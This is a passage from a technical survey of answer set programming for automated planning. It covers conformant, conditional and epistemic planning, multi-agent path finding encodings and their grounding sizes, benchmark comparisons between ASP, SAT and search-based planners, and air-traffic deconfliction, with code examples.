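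Constraints on the whole plan are just as easy to add. To require that latch 1 be up before the agent opens latch 2, one line is enough:

```
:- occ(open(2),T), not holds(up(1),T).
```

Three of the six suitcase plans satisfy this constraint. A constraint can also compare distant times, limit how often an action occurs, or refer to facts from a database. Expressing such a requirement in PDDL often requires extra fluents to record what has happened so far, and not every planner accepts the more advanced parts of the language. The 2018 version of plasp did not accept action costs, numeric fluents or actions with durations in its PDDL input, so a programmer who needed them had to write those rules directly in ASP.

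## Planning when the agent does not know the full state

The direct encoding needs a value for every fluent at time 0, but an agent often lacks some of these. The standard example is the *bomb in the toilet*. A package may contain a live bomb, and dunking the package in a toilet disarms the bomb. The agent can dunk only if the toilet is not clogged, and flushing unclogs it. In the version that Son and colleagues use, the agent does not know whether the bomb is armed or whether the toilet is clogged, so there are four possible starting states. The plan "flush, dunk" is conformant because it works from all four, while "dunk" alone works from only two.

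### Why a free choice of starting state is not enough

The obvious change to the encoding is to let the solver fill in the unknown values:

```
1 { holds(F,0) ; holds(neg(F),0) } 1 :- fluent(F).
```

At a horizon of 2, this program has ten answer sets, one for each "yes" in the table.

| Plan | Armed, clogged | Armed, clear | Not armed, clogged | Not armed, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flush, dunk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
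| dunk, flush | no | yes | no | yes |
| dunk, dunk | no | yes | no | yes |
| flush, flush | no | no | yes | yes |

When a package may contain a live bomb, the solver may return the plan "flush, flush", which never touches the package. The solver picks the starting state along with the plan, so it can pick one without a live bomb. Each answer set shows only that a plan works from one starting state, which makes the plan optimistic but not necessarily conformant. Adding constraints does not help, because a constraint tests one answer set at a time and a conformant plan must work from every possible starting state. This requirement makes conformant planning Σ2P-complete.

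### DLV-K: propose a plan, then search for a failure

DLV-K, the planning front end of DLV, splits the work between two programs. One produces an optimistic plan, as above. The other takes that plan as fixed and searches for a starting state from which it fails. If there is none, DLV-K returns the plan, and otherwise it asks for another one. In clingo's syntax, the check for "flush, dunk" consists of the usual rules for effects and inertia plus these lines:

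```
occ(flush,0).  occ(dunk,1).
1 { holds(F,0) ; holds(neg(F),0) } 1 :- fluent(F).
notex :- occ(A,T), not possible(A,T).
goal  :- holds(neg(armed),n).
:- goal, not notex.
```

The atom `notex` means that the agent cannot carry out the plan. The last line discards every starting state from which the plan succeeds, so any remaining answer set describes a failure. The plan "flush, dunk" leaves no answer sets, while "dunk" alone leaves two, both with a clogged toilet.

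If a programmer copies the planning program without replacing the constraint `:- occ(A,T), not possible(A,T)`, the check wrongly accepts "dunk" as safe. The constraint discards the clogged states, and the last line discards the others. For the same reason, contradictions between fluents after time 0 must produce `notex` instead of eliminating the candidate.

Son and colleagues note that the check is exact for consistent domains and also works when actions are nondeterministic. In the two-pump plant from the first section, it would find the course of events in which pump 2 starts and pump 1 stays idle.

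The loop can be slow if most optimistic plans fail. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* includes a test with ten packages, one of which holds the bomb. Ten steps with one dunk per step give 10¹⁰ sequences, all of them optimistic because the bomb might be in a package that the agent dunks. Only the 10! = 3,628,800 sequences that dunk every package are conformant. A solver that proposed plans at random would need about 2,756 attempts on average to find one.

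Action costs complicate the loop further. The lowest-cost optimistic plan for the original problem is to do nothing, which fails if the bomb is live, while the lowest-cost conformant plan has two actions. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (2011) describes how DLV-K therefore checks plans during optimisation, so that only plans that pass can count as the best so far.

Eiter and colleagues avoid much of this work by leaving unknown fluents without a value. Dunking requires `holds(neg(clogged),T)`, which the program cannot derive until the agent has flushed, so every optimistic plan for the bomb problem is also conformant. They report that such encodings ran considerably faster in DLV-K and outperformed several specialised conformant planners of the early 2000s. They point out that the bomb problems are computationally easy and that guessing complete states makes them artificially hard.

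Leaving unknown values blank can lead to unjustified conclusions in some encodings. Suppose an alarm is silent, and the agent does not know whether it is switched on. Opening a window sets off the alarm if it is switched on. In the direct encoding, the effect rule never applies because the switch has no value, so inertia keeps the alarm silent and the program treats the silence as certain.

### Approximation: tracking what is certain and what is possible

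The planner CPASP handles blank values safely by also recording what might be true. `ph(F,T)` means that F possibly holds at time T, and `de(F,T)` means that the last action certainly made F true. Two of its rules are:

```
ph(F,T+1)       :- fluent(F), time(T), T < n,
                   not holds(neg(F),T), not de(neg(F),T+1).
holds(neg(F),T) :- fluent(F), time(T), T > 0, not ph(F,T).
```

A fluent may be true at the next step unless it was certainly false before or the action certainly makes it false. If it cannot be true, it is certainly false. The same rules apply with true and false swapped, and another rule makes an effect possible whenever its condition might hold. In the alarm example, the alarm may ring after the window opens, so the program no longer derives that the alarm is silent.

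For the bomb, the program derives the following:

| Time | Certain | Unknown | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | armed, clogged | flush |
| 1 | not clogged | armed | dunk |
| 2 | not clogged, not armed | | |

For 30 unknown fluents, the approximation needs at most 60 `ph` atoms per time step, instead of a separate case for each of a billion starting states. Every plan it finds is correct, and because it reduces conformant planning to an NP problem, a normal program and a single solver call are enough.

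However, it misses some plans because it cannot reason by cases. Son and colleagues give the example of an action that makes f true if g holds and also if g does not hold. The action always makes f true, but the program can derive neither condition, so it finds no plan. The trace above depends on a law that dunking leaves the bomb disarmed. If the law instead reads "dunking disarms the bomb if it is armed", as in Son and colleagues' version, the condition is unknown at time 1 and the program cannot derive the goal. The two laws describe the same physical behaviour, so the wording of a law can determine whether the planner succeeds.

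In a second example from Son and colleagues, the approximation misses a case distinction in the static laws. One law makes g true when f and h are true, and another makes g true when f is true and h is false. An action that makes f true therefore always makes g true, but the approximation does not derive g. Researchers have found conditions on the laws that rule out such gaps, and most planning benchmarks meet them. The exceptions usually involve "either-or" information about the starting state.

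CPASP did well against DLV-K and other logic-based planners, especially in domains with static laws, but specialised planners scaled better on common benchmarks. Son and colleagues attribute this to the lack of search heuristics and the resources grounding requires. Even small instances of those benchmarks can have 2¹⁰ starting states and plans of 50 steps, and in most cases the grounder fails before solving begins.

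### Quantified ASP: stating "for all starting states" directly

Fandinno, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Incomplete Information in Quantified Answer Set Programming*, show that conformant planning takes three parts in ASP(Q), the quantified language of Amendola and colleagues:

1. *There is an answer set* of the program that chooses the actions,
2. such that *for all answer sets* of the program that describes the starting states,
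3. *there is an answer set* of the program that contains the effects, executability conditions and goal.

For the bomb, part 2 has four answer sets, and at a horizon of 2 only the plan "flush, dunk" satisfies the whole program. The order of the parts matters. Suppose a cleaning robot must sweep every unoccupied room, must not sweep an occupied one, and knows only that exactly one of two rooms is occupied. No conformant plan exists, but if the programmer swaps parts 1 and 2, the program reports success because every starting state has *some* plan, even though the robot cannot tell which plan to use.

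Fandinno and colleagues' own language, QASP, quantifies over atoms rather than answer sets. In the robot example, two atoms record which rooms are clean and two record which are occupied, so "for all" covers 16 combinations, of which only eight are real starting states. A combination in which both rooms are occupied violates the description of the start, so a plain program has no answer set for it and the solver finds no plan. The encoding therefore derives a special atom for impossible combinations that switches off the remaining rules and the goal test.

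The same technique supports *assumption-based planning*. The solver may assume that room 1 is occupied, as long as this is true in at least one starting state, and return "go, sweep" as a plan that works under this assumption. Starting states that contradict the assumption count as impossible combinations.

Fandinno and colleagues translated these programs into quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), logical formulas with "there is" and "for all". They compared four QBF solvers with CPASP running on clingo, and limited each run to 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The table gives the average time in seconds to find a shortest conformant plan, counting each timeout as 1,800 seconds, with the number of timeouts in brackets.

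| Domain | Instances | CPASP | QASP with the best QBF solver, CAQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six variants of the bomb problem | 30 | 347 (4) | 428 (6) |
| Domino | 6 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Ring | 5 | 673 (1) | 281 (0) |
| Ring, agent's own room unknown | 5 | 1,800 (5) | 246 (0) |

Over all nine domains, QASP averaged 343 seconds and CPASP 505, but this lead comes entirely from the last row, where the approximation can never find a plan. Without that row, QASP averaged 356 seconds and CPASP 344. When the plan length was known in advance, CPASP solved the bomb problems in under a second, while QASP averaged up to 14 seconds per variant. It therefore makes sense to try the approximation first and use quantifiers if it finds no plan. The choice of QBF tools also matters a great deal, as CAQE timed out 18 times alone and six times with a preprocessor that simplified the formula.

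The first solver for ASP(Q), qasp, also translated programs into QBFs, but the translation sometimes ran out of memory before it had produced a formula. Faber, Mazzotta and Ricca (2023) presented a successor, PyQASP, in *An efficient solver for ASP(Q)*. PyQASP simplifies each program using atoms whose values are already certain, and it selects a QBF solver automatically. When the universally quantified programs follow the usual guess-and-check pattern, it also produces formulas in the format QBF solvers take as input. It outperformed qasp on known benchmarks.

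The most recent system, CASPER, returns to DLV-K's idea of searching for failures but makes better use of each one. It starts from a simplified problem and refines it with every counterexample. Suppose it proposes "flush, flush", which fails when the bomb is armed and the toilet clogged. Requiring later plans to succeed from that state too leaves only "flush, dunk", whereas DLV-K would have rejected just one plan. Cuteri, Mazzotta and Ricca (2026), in *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints*, extended CASPER to handle weak constraints, so it can look for a conformant plan of minimum cost. They also proved that weak constraints do not raise the complexity class of deciding whether a two-quantifier program has a solution. An earlier translation had needed an extra quantifier.

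### Plans that branch on observations

Some problems have no conformant plan but become solvable if the agent can check the state. Son and colleagues describe a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked. It knows that the window is not open, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed sequence of actions works from both states. The robot needs a *conditional plan*: check the window, then flip the lock only if the window is unlocked.

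An ASP encoding can represent such a plan as a grid of time steps and paths. The atom `holds(F,T,P)` means that F is true at time T on path P. A *sensing action*, which changes only what the agent knows, continues the current path with one possible result and starts a new path for each of the others. The goal must hold at the end of every path in use. Checking the window produces three paths, one of which contradicts the agent's knowledge that the window is not open. The encoding counts the goal as reached on that path, so the solver does not have to plan for an impossible case.

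This encoding uses the same approximation as CPASP, so it needs only one solver call but misses some plans. The programmer also has to supply the maximum number of paths, and ten independent yes-or-no observations can require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

QASP avoids writing out the tree by alternating quantifiers. It requires that there is a first action such that for each observation there is a second action, and so on, with the result reaching the goal from every starting state. As before, combinations in which an observation disagrees with the actual state count as impossible. On 39 conditional problems, including bomb problems with sensors and a medical diagnosis domain, CAQE took 166 seconds on average to find a shortest plan and timed out three times, while the approximation took 628 seconds and timed out 12 times. However, the approximation returns the whole plan, while QASP returns only its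 first action, so the agent has to act, observe and solve again.

*Hybrid Conditional Planning using Answer Set Programming* (2017) presents a third approach, designed for robots. According to Fandinno and colleagues, the planner computes many ordinary plans in parallel, reuses those it has already found, and joins them into a graph that branches at the sensing actions. Its rules can also call outside programs through special atoms.

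### Policies for actions with uncertain outcomes

A gripper that sometimes drops its block presents a different problem. The robot sees the result of each attempt, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees success. The natural solution is a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state: while the block is on the table, try to grab it. Researchers call this setting fully observable non-deterministic planning. If the states are few enough to list, a short program finds such policies:

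```
reach(S)  :- start(S).
1 { do(S,A) : possible(A,S) } 1 :- reach(S), not goal(S).
reach(S2) :- reach(S1), do(S1,A), next(S1,A,S2).
safe(S)   :- goal(S).
safe(S1)  :- do(S1,A), next(S1,A,S2), safe(S2).
:- reach(S), not safe(S).
```

Here `next(S1,A,S2)` lists every possible outcome of an action. The constraint requires that the goal be reachable from every state the policy can lead to. It allows grabbing, which either succeeds or returns the robot to the table, where it can try again. It rules out any action that might smash the block, because the goal can't be reached once the block is broken. Without the rule against circular support, a state that leads only back to itself would count as safe.

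Such a policy succeeds unless the gripper fails forever. If the agent needs success within a bounded number of steps, all outcomes must be safe, not just one:

```
safe(S1) :- do(S1,A), safe(S2) : next(S1,A,S2).
```

If this version replaces the fifth rule, the program rejects the grabbing policy, because it could derive that the state "on the table" is safe only if it had already derived that. Both versions need an atom for each state, and 20 independent fluents produce 1,048,576 states.

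When outcome probabilities matter, ASP can describe a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities. In *Answer Set Programming for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2017), choice rules list the possible outcomes of an action. *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2019) applies this idea to spatial puzzles and uses the answer sets to find the reachable states and permitted transitions. Choosing the policy with the best expected result also requires numerical methods.

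### Epistemic planning: what agents know about each other

In *epistemic planning*, a goal can be about what agents know, for example "Anne knows how the coin landed, and Bob does not know that she knows". The planner must represent what each agent considers possible, including what other agents might know, so a set of possible states is no longer enough.

The usual representation of agents' knowledge is a *Kripke model*, a graph of possible worlds. For each agent, arrows lead from a world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. The agent knows a fact in a world if the fact is true in every world the agent's arrows reach from it. Suppose a coin lies heads up in a closed box. The model has two worlds, heads and tails, and each of the two agents considers both possible.

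Anne now peeks into the box while Bob is distracted. The action has two events: "Anne sees heads", which requires heads, and "nothing happens", which is what Bob believes. The standard update pairs every world with every event that can occur in it. This gives three worlds:

- heads, and Anne has seen it (the actual world);
- heads, and nothing has happened;
- tails, and nothing has happened.

In the actual world, Anne considers only that world possible, while Bob considers only the other two possible, which are copies of the original worlds. If both events can occur in every world, each action doubles the number of worlds, so two worlds become 64 after five actions and more than two million after 20.

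*Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) presents PLATO, a planner built on a more compact structure. A *possibility* stores the truth values of the fluents and, for each agent, a set of other possibilities. When Anne peeks, Bob's part of the new possibility can point to the two old ones, so PLATO doesn't need to copy them. PLATO covers actions that change the world, sensing actions and announcements. In each case, an agent may see everything, notice only that the action takes place, or miss it entirely. PLATO begins with 2ᵏ candidate worlds for k unknown fluents, removes those that contradict common knowledge, and extends the plan step by step through multi-shot solving.

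Burigana and colleagues compared PLATO with EFP 2.0, a specialised epistemic planner that can use either Kripke models or possibilities. The times are in seconds, with a limit of 25 minutes.

| Problem | PLATO | EFP 2.0, Kripke | EFP 2.0, possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective communication, 9 agents, 10 steps | 839.27 | 7.36 | 1.78 |
| Collaboration, 3 agents, 7 steps | 56.48 | 142.06 | 12.37 |
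| Coin in the box, 3 agents, 7 steps | 16.18 | 38.26 | 6.00 |
| Assembly line, beliefs nested 8 deep | 17.55 | 883.87 | 150.92 |
| Assembly line, common belief | 128.02 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

EFP 2.0 with possibilities is faster in every row but one. PLATO does well on deeply nested beliefs ("Anne believes that Bob believes that…") because it represents each formula by a ground atom, whereas EFP 2.0 follows every path through the model. Common belief, which requires everyone to believe a fact, to believe that everyone believes it, and so on, takes PLATO a lot of computation because the program has to derive which worlds each group can reach. In Grapevine, a domain about sharing secrets, increasing the plan length from 3 to 7 raised the number of ground atoms from 28,615 to 302,623 and the time from about one second to 1,067 seconds. Grounding took only 17 of those seconds.

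PLATO's successor, DELPHIC, extends possibilities to arbitrary combinations of events. To isolate the effect of the representation, *DELPHIC* (Burigana, Felli and Montali, 2023) compares two nearly identical ASP encodings, one with possibilities and one with Kripke models. In one sequence of five actions, the Kripke version produced 126 worlds in total, which matches doubling at each step (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64), while DELPHIC needed 15 possibilities. On a two-agent collaboration problem with a seven-step plan, DELPHIC took 66 seconds and 636,799 atoms, while the Kripke version took 255 seconds and 1,652,783 atoms. At eight steps both exceeded the ten-minute limit. DELPHIC's atom count had more than quadrupled between six and seven steps, so the compact representation postpones the rapid growth by a step or two, and in the worst case it saves nothing.

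Researchers have recently tried to guide the search instead. Briglia and Fabiano (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained graph neural networks on solved problems to estimate how far an epistemic state is from the goal. These estimates improved scaling over standard baselines, but in a search-based planner rather than in ASP.

It is undecidable in general whether an epistemic planning problem has a solution, so no planner can settle every case. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) proves undecidability for actions that have preconditions but do not change any facts. The number of distinct epistemic states can be infinite, so there is no general equivalent of the 15-step limit for the suitcase.

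## Planning for several agents that share a world

Plans that work for each agent alone can fail when the agents carry them out at the same time. Two robots may meet head-on in a corridor, or one may take a tool that the other needs. If one planner controls all the agents and knows the starting state, a few additions to the direct encoding prevent such conflicts.

### Joining single-agent programs

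Son and colleagues start from one planning program per agent and add the agent's name to its fluents and actions, so that `carrying(box)` becomes `carrying(r1,box)`. The joint program contains the inertia rules only once because they are the same for every agent. The choice rule now selects one action per agent and step:

```
1 { occ(A,T) : action(R,A) } 1 :- agent(R), time(T), T < n.
```

Fifty robots with five actions each have about 9 × 10³⁴ joint actions at every step, but the rule that picks one action for each robot expands into only 250 atoms per step. Every agent needs an idle action whose name includes the agent, as in `noop(r1)`. If all the robots share a single `noop`, one idle robot makes all the others idle, because the shared atom counts as each robot's one action.

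Constraints exclude actions that conflict. If there is only one charger, two robots cannot use it in the same step:

```
:- occ(charge(R),T), occ(charge(S),T), R < S.
```

Two robots that reach for the same hammer need a similar constraint, as did the single robot with two grippers.

For actions that need several agents, Son and colleagues introduce a collective action with its own executability conditions, from which the program derives each agent's part. If two robots have to lift a table together, the rules could look like this:

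```
{ occ(lift_table,T) } :- time(T), T < n.
occ(lift(R),T) :- occ(lift_table,T), carrier(R).
:- occ(lift(R),T), not occ(lift_table,T).
```

The first line lets the solver choose the collective action, the second gives each robot its part, and the third stops a robot from lifting its end alone.

### Multi-agent path finding

In *multi-agent path finding*, robots start at different vertices of a graph, and each has its own target. At every step, a robot moves to a neighbouring vertex or waits. Two robots may not be at the same vertex at the same time, and they may not swap places along an edge. In an example from Son and colleagues, robot r1 has to get from vertex 2 to vertex 5, and r2 from vertex 4 to vertex 3:

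```
1 --- 2 --- 4 --- 5
      |
      3
```

A complete program is short:

```
edge(1,2).  edge(2,3).  edge(2,4).  edge(4,5).
edge(V,U) :- edge(U,V).
robot(r1).  start(r1,2).  goal(r1,5).
robot(r2).  start(r2,4).  goal(r2,3).

at(R,V,0) :- start(R,V).
{ move(R,U,V,T) : edge(U,V) } 1 :- robot(R), T = 0..n-1.
:- move(R,U,V,T), not at(R,U,T).
at(R,V,T+1) :- move(R,U,V,T).
at(R,V,T+1) :- at(R,V,T), T < n, not move(R,V,W,T) : edge(V,W).
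:- goal(R,V), not at(R,V,n).

:- at(R,V,T), at(S,V,T), R < S.
:- move(R,U,V,T), move(S,V,U,T), R < S.
```

The last two lines forbid collisions, and the lines above them would also work for a single robot. In the swap constraint, both moves must have the same time. Son and colleagues print a variant in which the second move happens at T+1, which allows swaps.

Small changes cover related problems. If a team of robots can divide its targets freely, one constraint replaces the goal test:

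```
:- target(G,V), not at(R,V,n) : team(R,G).
```

Son and colleagues cite a 2017 implementation by Nguyen and others as evidence that ASP solves this version efficiently. Edges can also take different amounts of time to cross. In the encoding in *Implementing Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2026), a travelling robot is at no vertex until it arrives. The vertex constraint therefore doesn't apply to robots in transit, and ruling out head-on meetings on a long edge requires a constraint that compares travel times.

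### Counting the collision constraints

The two collision constraints can make the ground program very large. Suppose 50 robots share an open 20 × 20 grid, which has 400 vertices and 760 edges, and the time points run from 0 to 40. The table gives upper limits, before the grounder removes positions that a robot cannot reach.

| Constraint | Ground instances |
|---|---|
| Vertex, each pair of robots in both orders (`R != S`) | 40,180,000 |
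| Vertex, each pair once (`R < S`) | 20,090,000 |
| Vertex, counting robots | 16,400 |
| Swap, on positions, for any two vertices | 15,680,000,000 |
| Swap, on moves along edges (`R < S`) | 74,480,000 |
| Swap, on edges in use | 30,400 |

The first figure is 50 × 49 ordered pairs of robots, times 400 vertices, times 41 time points. The counting version has one constraint for each vertex and time point:

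```
:- 2 { at(R,V,T) : robot(R) }, vertex(V), T = 0..n.
```

Each of these 16,400 constraints lists 50 atoms, for a total of 820,000 atom occurrences. The solver only has to count, as with the limit on moving robots in the section on solvers.

The figure of 15.68 billion instances comes from a swap rule that Son and colleagues give. The rule compares the robots' positions at times T and T+1 without requiring an edge between them, so the grounder also generates instances for pairs of vertices at opposite ends of the map. Restricting the rule to neighbouring vertices removes more than 99% of the instances.

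The version in the last row first records which edges are in use, without the robots' names:

```
used(U,V,T) :- move(R,U,V,T).
:- used(U,V,T), used(V,U,T), U < V.
```

The first rule has 3,040,000 instances, compared with the 74 million it helps to avoid. Dropping the names is safe because a robot makes at most one move per step and so cannot swap places with itself.

### An encoding that grows linearly with the number of robots

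An ASP encoding that Erdem and others published in 2013 compares robots in pairs, so doubling the number of robots roughly quadruples the number of collision constraints. Gómez, Hernández and Baier (2020), in *Solving Sum-of-Costs Multi-Agent Pathfinding with Answer-Set Programming*, presented the first ASP encoding whose ground size grows only linearly with the number of robots. It works on grids and records every movement without the robot's name:

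```
goes_right(X,Y,T) :- at(R,X,Y,T),   exec(R,right,T).
goes_left(X,Y,T)  :- at(R,X+1,Y,T), exec(R,left,T).
```

Here `goes_right(X,Y,T)` means some robot crosses from cell (X,Y) to the cell on its right, and `goes_left(X,Y,T)` means some robot crosses the same border in the other direction. Similar atoms represent upward and downward moves and robots that stay where they are.

The encoding must record the direction from which a robot enters a cell, because a single atom for "someone enters this cell" would be true whether one robot entered or two. If two robots enter from different sides, two different atoms are true, and a constraint can forbid that combination. Two robots could enter from the same side only if they had shared a cell at the previous step, which the constraints already forbid.

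Twelve constraints per cell and step are enough to prevent collisions. Six forbid two robots from entering a cell from different sides, four forbid a robot from entering a cell where another stays, and two forbid swaps. On the 20 × 20 grid with 50 robots, this makes at most 192,000 constraints, plus about four million instances of the rules that define the movement atoms. With 100 robots, the number of rule instances doubles to about eight million and the number of constraints stays the same, whereas the pairwise vertex rule grows from 40 million to 162 million instances.

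Gómez and colleagues also compute shortest paths before grounding. If a robot would be seven moves from its target with only five steps left, the program contains no atom for that position at that time. On 20 × 20 grids, this cut the average grounding time by a factor of 1.98 and the solving time by a factor of 1.74. *A Compact Answer Set Programming Encoding of Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Gómez Araya, Hernández and Baier Aranda, 2021) describes the method in more detail.

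Asín Achá, López and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding*, went a step further and let the solver choose a direction for each cell instead of an action for each robot. Any robot in the cell then has to follow that direction:

```
{ shift(X,Y,A,T) : action(A) } = 1 :- free(X,Y), T = 0..n-1.
:- shift(X+1,Y,left,T), shift(X,Y,right,T).
```

The swap constraint now directly links two of the solver's choices, which speeds up propagation. This encoding checks for vertex collisions by counting robots, as shown above. Empty cells also receive a direction, so a program that lists all answer sets returns the same plan many times unless it ignores the `shift` atoms.

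### Minimising the total cost

A plan with the fewest steps does not always involve the least movement. The usual measure, the *sum of costs*, adds up the steps each robot takes before it stops at its target for good, including waits. In an example by Gómez and colleagues, three robots stand in a row, and the first has to get past the other two, which are already at their targets. It can drive straight through in three steps while the others step aside and return, at a total cost of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or drive around them in five steps at a total cost of 5.

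To find the cheapest plan, Gómez and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first raise the horizon until a plan exists, beginning with the longest of the robots' shortest paths. They then solve once more with a longer horizon and minimise the cost. The second horizon is

T_max = T₀ + c − c₀ − 1

where c is the cost of the plan from the first stage, and T₀ and c₀ are the number of steps and the cost if the robots could pass through each other. A cheaper plan costs at most c − 1, so all the delays in it add up to at most c − 1 − c₀. Even if one robot suffers every delay, it arrives by T_max. In the example, T_max = 3 + 8 − 3 − 1 = 7, which leaves room for the five-step plan.

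The last call takes much of the time because its program is the largest. *A Theoretical Bound Which Improves the Performance of Compilation-Based Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Lopez, Asin-Acha and Baier, 2025) splits the robots into groups and solves each group separately to better estimate the unavoidable cost. This made the bound 21.2% smaller on average and shrank the encodings by about a third. On 2,890 problems, the paper's solver, ReBo, solved 4.9% more than a leading solver. ReBo's way of choosing groups does not guarantee an optimal plan, but every plan it found in these tests was optimal.

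Another method gives the robots a shared delay allowance, starting at zero, and raises it by one until a plan exists. The first plan found has the lowest cost. In the example, a plan appears when the allowance reaches 2. *Improving the Sum-of-Cost Methods for Reduction-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers* (Kaminski, Schaub and colleagues, 2024) brings to ASP two methods that SAT-based planners use to minimise the sum of costs.

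### ASP against search-based and SAT-based planners

ASP does best on small, crowded maps. Gómez and colleagues compared it with ICBS-h, a *conflict-based search* planner, by measuring how many robots each could handle on empty grids before it failed on more than half of the problems, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Conflict-based search planners find a path for each robot separately and add restrictions only where two paths collide.

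| Grid | Quadratic ASP encoding | Linear ASP encoding | ICBS-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 26 | 32 | 16 |
| 16 × 16 | 48 | 70 | 52 |
| 32 × 32 | 20 | 78 | 108 |

On the smallest grid, the linear encoding still worked with robots on about half of the cells. On the largest, it reached its limit with robots on 8% of them, because the program has atoms for every cell and step, even where collisions are unlikely. Gómez and colleagues considered grids of 512 × 512 cells impractical because of the grounding time.

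Asín Achá and colleagues compared more planners in 2022, with ten minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved. The grids have 20 × 20 cells and the warehouse has 9 × 21.

| Planner | 20–70 robots, 10% obstacles (of 260) | 20 robots, 0–70% obstacles (of 150) | Warehouse, 4–30 robots (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASP, direction per cell | 257 | 91 | 83 |
| ASP, linear encoding of Gómez and colleagues | 186 | 64 | 65 |
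| MaxSAT, direction per cell | 237 | 94 | 87 |
| SMT-CBS++ (SAT-based) | 185 | 68 | 64 |
| CBS-H2 (conflict-based search) | 156 | 68 | 50 |

MaxSAT solvers satisfy as many optional clauses as possible. Both planners that use a direction per cell did well, so the encoding seems to have mattered more than the choice between ASP and MaxSAT. Under a stricter rule that also forbids a robot from entering a cell in the same step that another leaves it, the ASP planner solved 273 problems and the older SAT-based planner MDD-SAT solved 215.

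In tests on larger grids with up to 120 robots, the new ASP planner solved the most problems at 32 × 32 and 40 × 40 cells, but BCP, which combines search with integer programming, solved more at 50 × 50. BCP was much faster on easy problems but made little progress on dense ones. For the ASP planner, grounding often took longer than search.

Other encodings are designed to avoid atoms for every time step. *Routing and Scheduling in Answer Set Programming applied to Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) represents the order in which robots pass each vertex instead of the times. One check in this encoding makes the ground program grow with the cube of the number of possible events, and the ordinary time-step encoding still performed well when robots could reach their targets fairly directly. *A General Framework for Dynamic MAPF using Multi-Shot ASP and Tunnels* (2025) uses multi-shot solving to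 handle maps or tasks that change during execution.

Surynek, who has long worked on SAT-based planners, writes in *Recent Progress in Compilation-Based Approaches for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) that specialised planners currently dominate the field, though he still considers the SAT-based ideas relevant. The survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) reports that ASP handles densely constrained problems well.

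SAT-based planning is also still improving. In *Modelling Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems by Integrating Connectivity and No-Collision Constraints*, Švancara, Barták and colleagues (2026) use a solver with a built-in check that a graph contains a path from start to target. The formula then only has to prevent collisions, which makes it smaller and faster to generate. They tested this method only against pure SAT encodings, so how it compares with ASP is unknown.

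### Scheduling flights over a city

A fleet of drones or air taxis poses a similar problem before take-off. *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (Sterlicchio, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) presents STRADA, an ASP encoding in which aircraft fly along one-way lanes. The solver picks a launch time for each flight within a requested interval and minimises total delay. Arrival times at each point follow from lane lengths and speeds.

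Aircraft must reach each end of a lane at least a minimum time apart, but this is not enough to keep them safe. In an example from Sterlicchio and colleagues, the minimum gap is 1 time unit. A slow flight enters a lane at time 14 and leaves it at 24. A faster one enters at 15 and leaves at 20. The gaps at both ends are large enough, but the faster aircraft has to pass through the slower one. STRADA therefore also requires flights to leave a lane in the order they entered it.

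Sterlicchio and colleagues compared clingo with the constraint programming solver Gecode on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and a limit of 15 minutes. They used invented flight data because no public dataset exists. Clingo was generally faster in tests with 15 to 400 flights over six hours, but it often ran out of time or memory from about 300 flights. Gecode used less memory but struggled at 75 flights in one of the three networks. Wider launch intervals also made the problem harder for clingo, since every possible launch minute adds atoms. It often ran out of memory at 100 flights when the intervals approached 50 minutes.

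With intervals of only three minutes, clingo could handle many more flights. On a 3 × 3 network, 500 flights took 2.26 seconds and 5,000 took 248 seconds. Ten times as many flights therefore took 110 times as long, which is slightly more than quadratic growth, although Sterlicchio and colleagues call it linear. This fits an encoding that compares flights in pairs. On a 5 × 5 network, 3,000 flights needed 53 MB, while 5,000 exhausted the memory at 7.10 GB. With quadratic growth, 5,000 flights would have needed about 150 MB. Sterlicchio and colleagues attribute this to the grounder, but their figures do not separate grounding from search.

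The comparison is weak evidence about constraint programming in general because Gecode is the only constraint solver it used. *ASP-FZN* (2025) reports that, on a different scheduling problem, the same ASP system did significantly worse with the constraint solver Chuffed than with CP-SAT.

### Merging separate plans

In *distributed planning*, each agent or group makes its own plan, and a controller combines the results. In the example with two robots, r1 plans to move 2→4→5 and r2 plans to move 4→2→3. If both start immediately, they swap places between vertices 2 and 4.

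To merge the plans, Son and colleagues keep every planned move in its original order but let the solver choose when it happens and add other moves. In terms of the program above, this takes three more rules, where `plan(r1,0,2,4)` is the first move in r1's own plan:

```
1 { map(R,I,J) : J = 0..n-1 } 1 :- plan(R,I,U,V).
:- map(R,I,J), map(R,K,L), I < K, J >= L.
:- plan(R,I,U,V), map(R,I,J), not move(R,U,V,J).
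```

The shortest merged plan takes four steps:

| Time | r1 at | r2 at | r1's next move | r2's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2→1 (added) | 4→2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1→2 (added) | 2→3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2→4 | wait |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4→5 | wait |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | | |

Three steps are not enough. The robots cannot pass each other at vertices 4 and 5, which form a dead end, so r2 has to reach vertex 2 before r1 can head for its target. To make room, r1 has to step aside to vertex 1 or 3 and come back, so it needs four moves instead of two. If robots may not enter a vertex that another is just leaving, the shortest plan takes six steps.

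If merging fails, the controller can raise the horizon or ask some agents for different plans. The merging program contains the whole central program plus the new rules, so merging this way can simplify the search but does not reduce grounding.

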